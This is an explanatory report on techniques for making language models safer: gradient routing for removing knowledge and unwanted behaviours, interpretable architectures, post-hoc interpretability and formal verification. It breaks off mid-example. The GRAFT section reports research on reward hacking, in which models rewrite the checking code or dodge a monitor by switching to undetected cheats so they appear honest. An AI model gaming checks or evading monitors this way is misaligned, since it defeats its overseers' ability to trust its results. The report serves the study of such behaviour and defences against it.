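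Deletion did more damage in a model with 700 million parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed just 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA". Deleting the chosen neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the model depended on those neurons for ordinary text too. A short round of fine-tuning on web text repaired most of the damage. After further training on two virology examples, the virology loss was still 0.18 above its starting point, compared with 0.03 for web text.

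In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues published selective gradient masking, which addresses this dependence. When the model trains on text that a classifier has confidently labelled as harmless, the software switches off the forget weights, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. The method also calculates all the gradients normally, then zeroes those of the retain weights just before the update. Cloud and colleagues had instead blocked the signals passing between layers, which disturbs the gradients of everything further back.

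They tested this on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. In each block of the network, they reserved one of 32 attention heads (the parts that relate words to each other) and 64 of 4,096 neurons. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. At any given level of general performance, the routed model was worse at predicting biology articles than either filtered model. This is possible because an article about a hospital, for example, can contain biology without being labeled as mainly about biology. The narrow filter leaves that article in, while the broad filter removes it along with its useful content.

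Gradient routing slowed learning. Shilov and colleagues give the extra compute needed to reach the same general performance as 6% in one place and 5% in another. That is a significant amount of compute in a frontier training run, but a modest one if the removal works. They also fine-tuned the models to relearn the biology. The routed model and the broadly filtered model each took 350 steps to match an unfiltered model, and the narrowly filtered model took 325. A model that had the knowledge removed after training, using a standard method, took only 50. The routed model may have resisted relearning partly because it was slightly weaker overall, since its advantage over a comparably weakened, narrowly filtered model disappeared late in the fine-tuning.

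Shilov and colleagues measured absorption directly by training a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories, with 144 million Spanish tokens left unlabelled. After they deleted the weights meant to hold Spanish, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, so less than 1% had leaked into the retained weights. The leakage fell as they increased the model size from 8 million parameters to 64 million. However, all of these models are thousands of times smaller than frontier models, and the tests measured how well they predict text, not whether they can help with a dangerous task. Removing knowledge also doesn't stop a user from pasting the missing information into a prompt.

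### Five models from one pretraining run

A developer might want to let a biosecurity laboratory use a model's knowledge of virology but not of nuclear physics. With filtering, each such combination needs its own pretraining run. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) proposed GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), a version of gradient routing that produces all the combinations in one run.

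Language models consist of repeated blocks, each with a layer of neurons called an MLP. GRAM places small extra modules beside that layer, one for each restricted subject. With E₁ as the main layer and E₂, E₃ and so on as the modules, the output is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + m₃E₃(h_in) + …

where each m is 1 if that module is switched on and 0 if it is off. A virology batch switches on the main layer and the virology module. It always updates the module, but updates the general-purpose weights only some of the time, half the time in the main experiment. Complete isolation would cost general performance, because virology papers also teach ordinary language and reasoning. On general text, the software occasionally switches on a random module so that the model works equally well with and without it.

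Roland and colleagues score a model by its compute ratio. A score of 0.6 on a kind of text means the model predicts it as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. On children's stories with four restricted topics, GRAM scored 0.94 on general stories, 0.95 on restricted topics left switched on and 0.77 on those switched off. Separately filtered models scored 0.96, 0.96 and 0.78. GRAM also scored close to filtered models when used in an 800-million-parameter model trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and code, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. One GRAM run roughly matched five filtered models at a fifth of the training compute.

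GRAM also stayed close to filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The gap between the full model and the model with subjects removed widened with size, as a developer would hope. But according to the paper's accompanying blog post, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones in absolute terms. Roland and colleagues ran the two largest sizes only once each.

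A simpler method did about as well in these tests. Roland and colleagues pretrained a model on the general data alone, then trained one LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter for each restricted subject. LoRA is a common technique that adds small matrices to a model and keeps its existing weights fixed. With the same total compute, this approach scored about the same as GRAM on general, retained and removed text in both the 800-million-parameter experiment and the scaling experiment. Models trained with either method also resisted attempts to reteach the removed subjects.

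GRAM did better in two situations. Its virology performance held steady when all four modules were on, while switching on all four LoRA adapters made performance worse on every kind of text. When half of the training data had no labels, GRAM scored 0.60 on removed subjects, against 0.85 for both LoRA and filtering (lower is better), though its general performance was slightly worse, at 0.96 against 0.99. The missing-label test used a 400-million-parameter model, and Roland and colleagues had to make the modules much smaller to get good results. They also removed labels without regard to content, whereas a real classifier probably misses the more unusual or better disguised documents. But they point out that their main tests favoured LoRA, because each subject had little data and the model went through it only once.

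A developer that already filters pretraining data has nearly everything the LoRA method needs. It could keep the documents it removes and fine-tune adapters on them with standard code. For a developer with accurate labels and only a few kinds of user, gradient routing therefore means more engineering for little gain. A developer would have reason to use it only if its labels were inaccurate or its customers needed several restricted subjects at once.

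Roland and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that the research was preliminary and that Anthropic had not applied it to its production models. Two of them work at Anthropic, and the company supplied compute for the scaling experiments.

### Moving the routing into adapters

Gradient routing might also solve reward hacking, in which a model trained with reinforcement learning earns a high reward in a way its developer didn't intend. A developer can use a monitor to detect hacks and subtract reward for them, but the model may then learn hacks that the monitor misses. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with a toy task in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. A small model earns extra reward for adding words such as "actually" to its answers, and the monitor catches "actually" but not "indeed". Under the penalty, the model switches from answering that a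 banana is "actually" yellow to answering that it is "indeed" yellow.

Their method, GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning), doesn't change the reward and uses the monitor only to decide which weights to update. It adds two adapters to a finished model, one for behaviour to retain and one for behaviour to forget, and freezes everything else. An attempt that the monitor doesn't flag updates both adapters. A flagged attempt updates only the forget adapter, with its gradient doubled for the same reason as in the two-weight example. Some batches run with the forget adapter switched off, on tasks without known hacks where possible, so that the model also trains in the form users will receive. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

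The main test used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on a number puzzle. For instance, the model has to write an expression that uses 44, 19 and 35 once each and equals 98. It returns the expression and the code that checks it, so it can cheat by changing the check. The monitor caught only checks rewritten to pass automatically. It missed a puzzle swapped for an easier one and a check that no longer required the model to use each number once. Ward and Hu's team had fine-tuned the model beforehand so that it cheated on 4.7% of attempts, which made cheating more likely to develop during training.

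With no countermeasure, the model learned to cheat on most attempts. With the reward penalty, it gave up the cheat that the monitor could detect but removed the once-only rule on about 26% of attempts, so a developer watching the monitor would have thought it was honest. GRAFT's model cheated on up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were on, and on 1.6% after Ward and colleagues deleted the forget adapter. On a version of the puzzle that made cheating impossible, it solved 79.2%, compared with 60.2% for the starting model, a gain of 19 percentage points that the paper's main text gives as roughly 16. The drop in cheating depended on the routing, because training both adapters on everything and then deleting one left a cheating rate of about 22%.

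Inoculation prompting, a competing technique, is even easier to adopt than GRAFT because it changes only the wording of training prompts. It reduced cheating less than GRAFT did in the main test, but it matched GRAFT on both cheating and puzzle-solving in a variant where cheating was possible on only half of the puzzles. The advantage of gradient routing may therefore depend on what share of a developer's training tasks allow cheating.

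Ward and colleagues also tried the method on Qwen3-32B, a larger model, by fine-tuning it on recorded coding sessions. About half of the sessions contained reward hacks, and only a fifth of those had labels. When a prompt told the models to look for exploits, the GRAFT model used none on 99 test tasks, while the untrained model and one trained on perfectly filtered data used them on about 30%. Most methods rarely cheated without that prompt, so the comparison without it is less informative. They did only one training run per method.

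GRAFT needs little extra compute. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the two adapters together have about 0.7% as many parameters as the model, and a run takes two to four hours on one H200 chip. Ward and colleagues found that GRAFT usually needs about as many training steps as ordinary reinforcement learning. A simple implementation calculates the predictions separately for each routing arrangement, but specialised code avoids most of the extra computation.

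Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks where penalties fail, and didn't measure how often penalties fail in real training. Their monitors in the reinforcement learning tests were simple rules, whereas a developer would probably use another language model. GRAFT often did worse than the penalty on the intended task, partly because deleting the forget adapter can also remove useful learning. GRAFT also can't help if the model cheats so consistently that it has no honest attempts to learn from.

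### What changes in the pipeline

Labels are the easiest requirement to meet for a developer who already filters training data. The same classifier can mark documents for routing instead of removing them, and the software can train on documents whose classification is uncertain without labels. GRAFT needs a monitor to evaluate each attempt, which adds work only if the developer doesn't already monitor training.

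Gradient routing complicates batching. Developers want each update to reflect a very large batch, so the software processes many small batches and adds up their gradients before changing any weights. If one small batch contains virology and the next contains general text, the sum mixes gradients that routing is supposed to keep apart. Roland and colleagues first avoided this by giving every small batch within an update the same routing, but then single updates no longer reflected the overall mix of data. They later wrote code that freezes the appropriate modules for each small batch separately. In a 200-million-parameter model, this raised GRAM's score on retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and its general score from 0.94 to 0.99. A developer who overlooked this problem could easily conclude that gradient routing doesn't work.

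A developer would also have to adapt the optimizer, the part of the software that turns gradients into weight changes. Most developers use a version of Adam, which keeps a running record of each weight's past gradients and so can keep changing a weight whose current gradient is zero. GRAM gives each module its own optimizer and runs it only when the module has received a gradient. In GRAFT, the problem is that Adam divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, which would largely cancel the doubling in the forget adapter. Ward and colleagues therefore calculate the typical size from the gradients before routing. They also change how the reinforcement learning algorithm scores attempts. It normally compares each attempt with the average for the same prompt, but flagged attempts tend to earn high rewards and would make honest ones look poor, so GRAFT leaves flagged attempts out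 of the average.

Distributed training is the least tested part. Roland and colleagues trained their 800-million-parameter models on eight chips, each working on different documents. Each update has to change the same modules on every chip. A frontier run splits the model itself across thousands of chips, so engineers would also have to decide where to put modules that only a tiny share of the data uses. Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. Their code already sends different tokens to different weights, which might make routing easier to add, but Shilov and colleagues didn't test their method on such a design. Roland and colleagues expect that using GRAM in production would take "significant effort" and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid.

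Nobody has shown what happens to a GRAM model in later stages of training. Instruction tuning and RLHF could strengthen or weaken the separation between modules, and Roland and colleagues leave the question open for the LoRA version too. If post-training on conversations about viruses updates the general-purpose weights, some of the removed knowledge could return. The developer would therefore have to extend the routing to later stages or exclude such conversations from them. It would also need to test every configuration it offers to users, which could be up to sixteen with four modules.

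| Version | New pretraining run? | New labels? | New training code? | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | Yes | Few, if a filter's classifier exists | Masks during prediction and before the update | Untested |
| GRAM | Yes | Few, if classifiers exist for each subject | Extra modules, separate optimizers and new batching | Untested, with several configurations to check |
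| LoRA on a filtered model | Only if the existing model is unfiltered | Few, if classifiers exist for each subject | Very little | Untested |
| GRAFT | No | A monitor's verdict on each attempt | Two adapters, with a modified optimizer and reward comparison | Can continue from a normal model file |

Selective gradient masking changes how the software applies gradients but keeps the developer's data sources, next-token objective and sequence of stages, so "rebuilding the pipeline" is too strong a description. It is more accurate for GRAM, which also changes the architecture, the optimizer and the batching. In both cases, the amount of new code is probably less of an obstacle than its place in pretraining, where a mistake can waste the most expensive run a company makes. Masking has been shown to work only up to 254 million parameters, and GRAM up to 5 billion. The claim that developers would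 also have to accept a weaker model has less support here. A slowdown of 5 or 6%, or a general score of 0.99, suggests a small loss of capability, provided that the loss doesn't grow at frontier scale.

A developer can apply GRAFT to a model it already has, during a training stage it already runs. The 32-billion-parameter experiment produced an ordinary model file that standard software could serve. The main complication is that GRAFT trains only adapters, so a company that updates all of a model's weights in reinforcement learning would have to change that practice or adapt GRAFT. Ward and colleagues found that LoRA adapters separated the behaviours less well than their own design, so existing LoRA code may not be enough.

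Ward and colleagues believe their experiments are the largest use of gradient routing so far, exceeding GRAM's 5 billion parameters. Their statement is some evidence that Anthropic had not already used the method in a frontier model, because one of them, Alex Cloud, works there and co-wrote all four gradient routing papers. However, a company could have used the method without disclosing it.

GRAFT fits existing pipelines so much better partly because it only confines behaviour that a model picks up during post-training. The pretrained weights stay frozen, so deleting an adapter can't remove anything the model already knew. A developer who wants to remove a model's knowledge of virology would still have to start at pretraining, either by using gradient routing or by filtering the training data.

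## What do interpretable architectures cost?

Gradient routing controls which weights learn from which data, but it doesn't help anyone read those weights. Interpretable architectures are meant to make a model's computation readable, and three published attempts differ widely in how much performance or compute they gave up to do so. Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic changed one function inside the network and lost almost no performance (*Softmax Linear Units*, 2022). Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI set most of the weights to zero, and their models needed 100 to 1,000 times more compute for the same capability (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). The company Guide Labs reports a small, fixed overhead for its model Steerling-8B (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026). All three attempts required a new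 pretraining run, so poor fit with existing training pipelines can't alone explain why the overhead varied.

### Why a new architecture needs a new model

Pretraining finds weights that work together in one function. If an engineer changes the function afterwards, later layers receive inputs unlike those they were trained on, and the predictions go wrong. Further training can repair some of the damage. But Madsen and colleagues argue that interpretability constraints work best while a model is still forming its internal representations, and they expect weaker guarantees when the constraints are added by fine-tuning.

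Much of the training pipeline also depends on the architecture. Developers use kernels, small programs written for a particular chip, to run each operation quickly, and a new operation may need a new kernel. They also have to retune settings such as the step size for a new architecture. Gao and colleagues searched for a new step size in every experiment and found that models with fewer non-zero weights needed larger steps.

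Before an expensive training run, developers predict how well the large model will perform by extrapolating from a series of small ones. Those predictions may not hold for a different architecture, so Guide Labs trained its own series, spanning a thousandfold range of compute. A new architecture can also change how a model is served. Standard software stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new one. The type of model that Guide Labs started from doesn't allow this, so the company had to redesign how its tokens use context to avoid the recomputation.

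Developers do take on this work when a new architecture makes models more capable, so it isn't prohibitive in itself.

### A cheap change that hid part of the model

Many neurons in an ordinary language model respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons and using each neuron for several features.

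Elhage and colleagues tried to discourage superposition by replacing the activation function, which determines how strongly each neuron passes on its input. The usual function treats every neuron separately. A softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · e^xᵢ / (e^x₁ + e^x₂ + …)

With four neurons, the inputs (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), because the strong signals suppress the weak ones. A feature held by a single neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), gets through almost unchanged. A feature spread evenly over all four shrinks from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). Training therefore favours giving each feature its own neuron.

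On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm, a standard step that rescales a list of numbers to a fixed size. With this addition, models from 10 million to about 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size. Training slowed by less than 1%.

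Some of the researchers then examined 60 neurons from each model without knowing which design each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron looking for a single rule that explained at least 80% of its strongest responses. In models with up to 40 layers, they found such a rule for about 60% of the neurons in the SoLU models and 35% in the ordinary ones. At 64 layers, the largest size, the rates were closer, at 42% and 33%.

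Unfortunately, LayerNorm also partly defeated the purpose of SoLU. When SoLU shrinks a feature because it is spread over many neurons, LayerNorm can scale it back up. One of the researchers checked about a thousand text examples for a neuron that seemed to represent "left" and "right". Among its weaker responses, he found many more unrelated examples after LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal, and he knew which examples were which. But it suggests that someone studying only the output of SoLU could overlook features the model relied on and wrongly believe they understood the model. Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in their main test too, because a neuron can have one meaning when it responds strongly and others when it responds weakly.

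Anthropic's researchers later trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This made superposition impossible, but the neurons still had several meanings. Bricken and colleagues explain why with a toy model that has one neuron, which is either on or off. Its data has four equally common features, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts the token after A perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Next-token training lowers the loss, so it favors the neuron with two meanings.

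Elhage and colleagues worried that an interpretable architecture that performed significantly worse would be a "tough sell" to companies. Adding LayerNorm to their design removed nearly all of the performance loss, and the code changes were small. Bricken and colleagues later concluded that changing the architecture could not produce a fully interpretable language model, and turned to analysing finished models. The approach failed mainly because it didn't make models interpretable enough, rather than because it fit poorly with training pipelines or reduced capability.

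### Setting most of the weights to zero

The OpenAI researchers mainly limited the connections between neurons, but they also let only about one neuron in four be active at a time. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections to trace.

They imposed this limit during training by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every update and setting the rest to zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a matrix can keep two of its four weights, which are 0.9, −0.3, 0 and 0. An update changes them to 0.88, −0.27, 0.29 and 0.02. The software keeps 0.88 and 0.29 and sets the other two to zero, so a new connection replaces an old one. This can happen only because the software calculates an update for every possible connection, including those at zero. They started training with every weight available and tightened the limit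 gradually, usually over the first half of the run.

Gao and colleagues trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of connected parts, or circuit, that could do it. A pruning algorithm learned an on-off switch for each part, minimizing both the error and the number of parts left on. It replaced the output of each part it switched off with that part's average value. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

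One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The model does this with 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and a second distinguishes single from double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Gao and colleagues also used another model's circuit to predict its mistakes. That circuit tracked how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, and the model began closing long nested lists with too few brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

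These models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than ordinary ones of comparable capability, both in training and in use. Much of the difference comes from the hardware, because AI chips get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On an H100, those units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. When the non-zero weights are scattered irregularly, the fast units spend nearly all their time multiplying by zero. The slower units can skip the zeros, but Gao and colleagues found them more efficient only when fewer than 1% of the weights were non-zero.

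Training also takes extra compute and memory. The software has to calculate gradients for every weight to decide which to keep, and the Adam optimizer stores running averages for every weight too. When Gao and colleagues stored fewer averages, the models learned noticeably worse. Starting with all the weights available would also take a lot of compute in a large run, although in some experiments reducing them to the final number much faster worked about as well.

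Some of this is a problem of fit with existing code. The team developed faster code for sparse models but mostly didn't use it in training, because it required reorganising their codebase in ways that slowed experiments. They believe more research could solve many of the software problems. But even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra space for wiring, because any weight might have to connect to any input, so it could never hold as much computation as a chip for ordinary models. Gao and colleagues therefore consider sparse models "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

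The team didn't set out to replace frontier models. In a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one member calls the need for special pretraining a downside that they accept because it makes the circuits so clean. Their next target is a series of interpretable research models up to the level of GPT-3, which is still some way off. They have had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

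Other kinds of sparsity may take much less compute. Mixture-of-experts models already skip most of their weights for each token, in blocks that chips handle well. In early experiments, shrinking each expert to a single neuron has improved both efficiency and interpretability, so the enormous penalty comes from scattered zero weights rather than from sparsity in general.

### Bridges to an ordinary model

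A developer might benefit from weight-sparse models without deploying one. Gao and colleagues took an ordinary model that was already trained and trained a weight-sparse model with the same number of layers. They also trained bridges, small components that convert one model's internal activations into the other's at each stage of the computation.

The training penalises translation errors. It also includes mixed runs, in which one model begins processing the text, a bridge translates its activations partway through, and the other model finishes. The output should match what the ordinary model would have produced alone. If the bridges work, a researcher can find a meaningful part in the sparse model, change it, and translate the change into the ordinary model.

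In one test, the researchers gave the ordinary model a string that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse partner, they found the part that represented the type of mark and calculated the change that would turn double into single. When they translated this change to the ordinary model and applied it, the model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon. The ordinary model had only four layers, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

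Bridges leave the production pipeline unchanged and make the expensive sparse training a separate research project. Building a sparse model that covers everything a frontier model can do would still cost too much. Gao and colleagues suggest covering only a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal, though nobody has shown that this works on a large model.

The pruned circuits also may not show what a model really does. A researcher who repeated the work with small models trained on simple stories also found smaller circuits in sparse models, though the difference was less clear on one task than on the other two. He then invented a nonsense task, in which the right continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 parts that did this with over 95% accuracy, although there was no reason for the model to have learned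 the task.

In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The pruning examples always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. Many circuits did this and failed almost completely on sentences about two men or two women, which the full model got right 81% of the time. The replication replaced deleted parts with zeros instead of average values, which may have made its circuits less faithful than OpenAI's. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their own circuits fall short of the strictest tests of faithfulness.

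The bridge experiments are less exposed to this problem. Pruning helped the researchers choose which part to change, but they then directly observed the effect on the ordinary model. The effect is good evidence that the chosen part matters, but not that the surrounding circuit is complete.

### Steerling-8B and its concept module

Guide Labs makes a narrower part of the model readable, with much smaller drawbacks. Most of the 8 billion parameters in its model, Steerling-8B, form a fairly conventional network. Just before the output layer, a concept module breaks the network's result into contributions from named concepts such as sports or gradient descent. Guide Labs had to change most of its training pipeline to use the module.

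| Part of the pipeline | Typical language model | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Text | Text labelled with up to 33,732 concepts |
| Architecture | The network's result goes straight to the output layer | The concept module comes in between |
| Training task | Predict the next token | Fill in tokens hidden at random |
| Loss | Prediction error | Prediction error plus three terms for the concept module |

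The fill-in task trains the model to treat a hidden word as missing information. A user can then hide a word in the prompt and measure its effect on the output without giving the model a kind of input that was absent from training.

No suitable set of concepts existed, so Guide Labs built one. It had a language model write tags for 44 million short passages, then grouped the tags into concepts and trained a much smaller model to label the full corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens. Labelling the corpus probably took roughly 3% as much compute as training Steerling-8B, because the labelling model was much smaller and, by the usual rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per parameter to read a token and six to train on it. The proportional increase in engineering effort over an ordinary data pipeline must have been far larger.

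For each token, the concept module splits the network's result h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is the sum of the contributions from labelled concepts, u is the sum from a much larger set of concepts that the model learns without labels, and ε is the remainder, or residual. The output layer computes each token's score by multiplying and adding, so the score splits into the same parts. Suppose "penalty" has a score of 5.0, with 2.5 from football, 0.5 from law, 1.5 from unlabelled concepts and 0.5 from the residual (again with invented numbers). Removing football lowers the score to 2.5, which the user can calculate without running the model again.

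The sum is always exact because Guide Labs defines the residual as whatever the concepts leave over. It would still be exact if a model put nearly everything into the residual. To prevent this, the company randomly removes the residual during training and trains the unlabelled concepts to capture what the labelled ones miss. Another loss term discourages the two sets of concepts from carrying the same information.

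Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.2 trillion tokens, followed by 150 billion tokens of midtraining. Its average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of similarly sized open models that used roughly 2 to 16 times more compute. The comparison shows that a model with interpretability constraints can be useful, but it doesn't isolate the constraints' effect on performance, because the models also differed in data, training task and amount of training.

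Guide Labs' scaling experiments are better evidence. They compared models trained with and without the concept module, using both next-token prediction and the fill-in task. Adding the module slightly reduced efficiency, and the reduction didn't grow over a thousandfold range of compute. As the models grew, the concepts became more accurate and accounted for more of the prediction. The module makes up 4% of the parameters in an 8-billion-parameter model, and Guide Labs expects that share to fall below 1% at frontier scale. However, these are the company's own results, and its largest model is small by frontier standards. The trends may not continue in larger models, since SoLU's advantage also looked steady until the largest model.

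*Steerling-8B*, a forum post published before the technical report, argued that training a model to match labelled concepts might make it look interpretable without those concepts affecting its decisions. The report answers part of this objection. The labelled concepts contribute directly to each token's score, so changing one has a predictable effect.

The objection is stronger when it concerns what the labels mean. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender. A user could remove the concept and see the predicted effect on the score without realizing that they had also removed information about gender. Guide Labs tries to limit this problem by sometimes replacing the model's own concept values with the correct labels during training. It also asked people to rate names for 34 of its concepts on a five-point scale, based on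 lists of associated words. They gave the automatic names 3.98 and names written by other people 3.50. The ratings support the choice of names, but they don't rule out hidden information in the trained model.

The concept module also explains only the last step. It can show that football raised the score of "penalty", but not how the earlier layers computed football's relevance. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable. OpenAI's sparse models come much closer to that goal, but the approach takes too many resources for any developer to use it on a frontier model.

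### Reading a finished model instead

Post-hoc methods, which analyse a model after ordinary training, are much easier to adopt. A probe is a small classifier that learns to recognise something, such as the topic of a text, from the model's internal activations. A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite a list of activations x as a combination of a few features from a large collection:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

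Each d is a direction in activation space, each f measures how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant. Bricken and colleagues used this method after giving up on changing the architecture. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples from a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and extracted between 512 and 131,072 features. The autoencoders are trained to copy activations accurately, not to predict tokens, so they avoid the incentive that had given single neurons several meanings.

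A developer can use either method without a new pretraining run or any change to the model's weights, so the model loses no capability. By 2024, Anthropic had moved from the one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Madsen and colleagues recount that its researchers found features there for the Golden Gate Bridge, emotional states and behaviours relevant to safety. Gao and colleagues cite later work that traced how such features influence each other in production models, although it couldn't fully explain how the models' attention works. Studying a commercial model is a weaker form of adoption than changing how one is trained, but neither SoLU nor weight sparsity has any documented use on a commercial model.

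Madsen and colleagues argue that these methods are popular but unreliable. A probe can detect information that the model never uses. Sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different features, and random versions have matched trained ones on some tests. Guide Labs has a commercial interest in this argument, but Bricken and colleagues also leave open whether a model is made of such features or they are just a convenient description.

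Developers can already use post-hoc methods to learn something about an existing model without retraining it, so an interpretable architecture has to provide enough additional or more reliable information to justify another pretraining run. Whether Steerling-8B does this depends more on the accuracy of its concept labels than on its small loss in capability.

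## What would formal verification and guaranteed-safe designs have to replace?

Sparse models and concept modules help people understand a network's calculations, but formal verification requires a proof that a computer can check line by line. How much a developer would have to replace depends on what the proof is about. Proofs about a neural network's own calculations would require a different and probably much smaller network. Proofs about the code a model writes require no change to the model. Proofs that a whole AI system is safe in its surroundings also require little change to training, but developers would have to replace the general-purpose chatbot with many specialised systems, each working only in a setting that experts have modelled mathematically.

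### Proofs about the network

A test shows how a network behaves on the inputs somebody tried, while a proof covers every input in a range. Here is a network with one input and two neurons (the numbers are invented):

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

Suppose x can be anything from 0 to 2, and the specification requires y to be at most 1.5. The network meets this limit because y rises from 0 to 1 and then stays there. A method called bound propagation can try to prove this automatically by tracking ranges of values through the network. The first neuron gives something between 0 and 2, and the second something between 0 and 1, so the method bounds y between −1 and 2. This is correct but too loose to prove the limit, because the method doesn't account for both neurons receiving the same x. The usual remedy is to split the range of x. If the software treats 0 to 1, 1 to 1.5 and 1.5 to 2 separately,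 the upper bounds on y are 1, 1.5 and 1.5, which completes the proof.

One input needed three pieces, so 100 inputs with three pieces each would give 3¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Better methods avoid much of this splitting, but size is still the main obstacle. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, argued in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for the tools to verify usefully. He added that a proof that treats a network's numbers as exact can be irrelevant to the real network, because computers round them. In standard double-precision arithmetic, for example, 0.1 plus 0.2 is slightly more than 0.3.

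Even with better tools, a developer would still need a property worth proving. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) points out that a specification about a network's inputs and outputs can express some useful properties, such as resistance to small malicious changes in the input, but not physical safety. For example, whether an instruction to open a valve is dangerous depends on what is in the pipe.

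Dalrymple's plan was to start from a frontier model and use fine-tuning, pruning or distillation to produce a network that is easier to verify. The developer could keep its pretraining, but it would deploy a different network, which would lose an unknown amount of capability. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the more drastic option of extracting the algorithm a network has learned and rewriting it as ordinary software. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such software would match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

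### Proofs about the output

Suppose a customer asks a model for a function that finds a whole number midway between a and b. The specification is that whenever 0 ≤ a ≤ b, the result m satisfies a ≤ m ≤ b. The obvious code, (a + b)/2, passes any test with small numbers. But a standard 32-bit integer can't exceed 2,147,483,647, so if a and b are both 1.5 billion, their sum typically wraps round to a negative number and the function returns −647,483,648.

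The expression a + (b − a)/2 avoids the problem. The difference b − a is between 0 and b, so it fits in the available space. Half of it, rounded down, is no more than b − a, so the result m is no more than b. A proof checker can confirm these steps for all 2.3 billion billion permitted pairs at once, which no set of tests could cover. However, the proof guarantees only what the specification requires. A function that always returned a would also pass, although a usually isn't midway, so people still have to check the specification.

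Engineers have already verified important software in this way, including seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). In its HACMS programme, the US defence research agency DARPA put seL4 and other verified components into real vehicles and had experts attack them. Nora Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that the components withstood sustained attacks, including on a crewed helicopter, but that the effort of writing proofs has scaled poorly with system size. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is paying teams to find out how far AI can change that. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page invites them to build production-grade security software with machine-checked proofs, working in eight-week cycles while a separate team tries to break the results.

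None of this affects how a developer trains its model. The proof supplies the evidence, so nobody needs to understand or trust the model that wrote the code. The customer has more to change, because it has to write a specification and use a programming language with a suitable proof checker. This is easier for some tasks, such as translating an old program from C to Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The new program should behave like the old one, so the old one supplies much of the specification. But a proof about one program is not evidence of what the model will do next.

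### Proofs about a system in its surroundings

Dalrymple, Skalse and their 15 co-authors, who include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, call an AI system guaranteed safe if three components together produce a quantitative guarantee about what it does in the world. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

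A water tank shows how the components work together (again with invented numbers). It holds 10 units, and an AI controller decides how much to pump in each minute, from 0 to 4 units. Nobody can predict exactly how much the town will draw, but the engineers are confident that it is always between 1 and 3 units. If L is the current level, u the amount pumped in and d the demand, the world model is

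L′ = L + u − d, with 1 ≤ d ≤ 3

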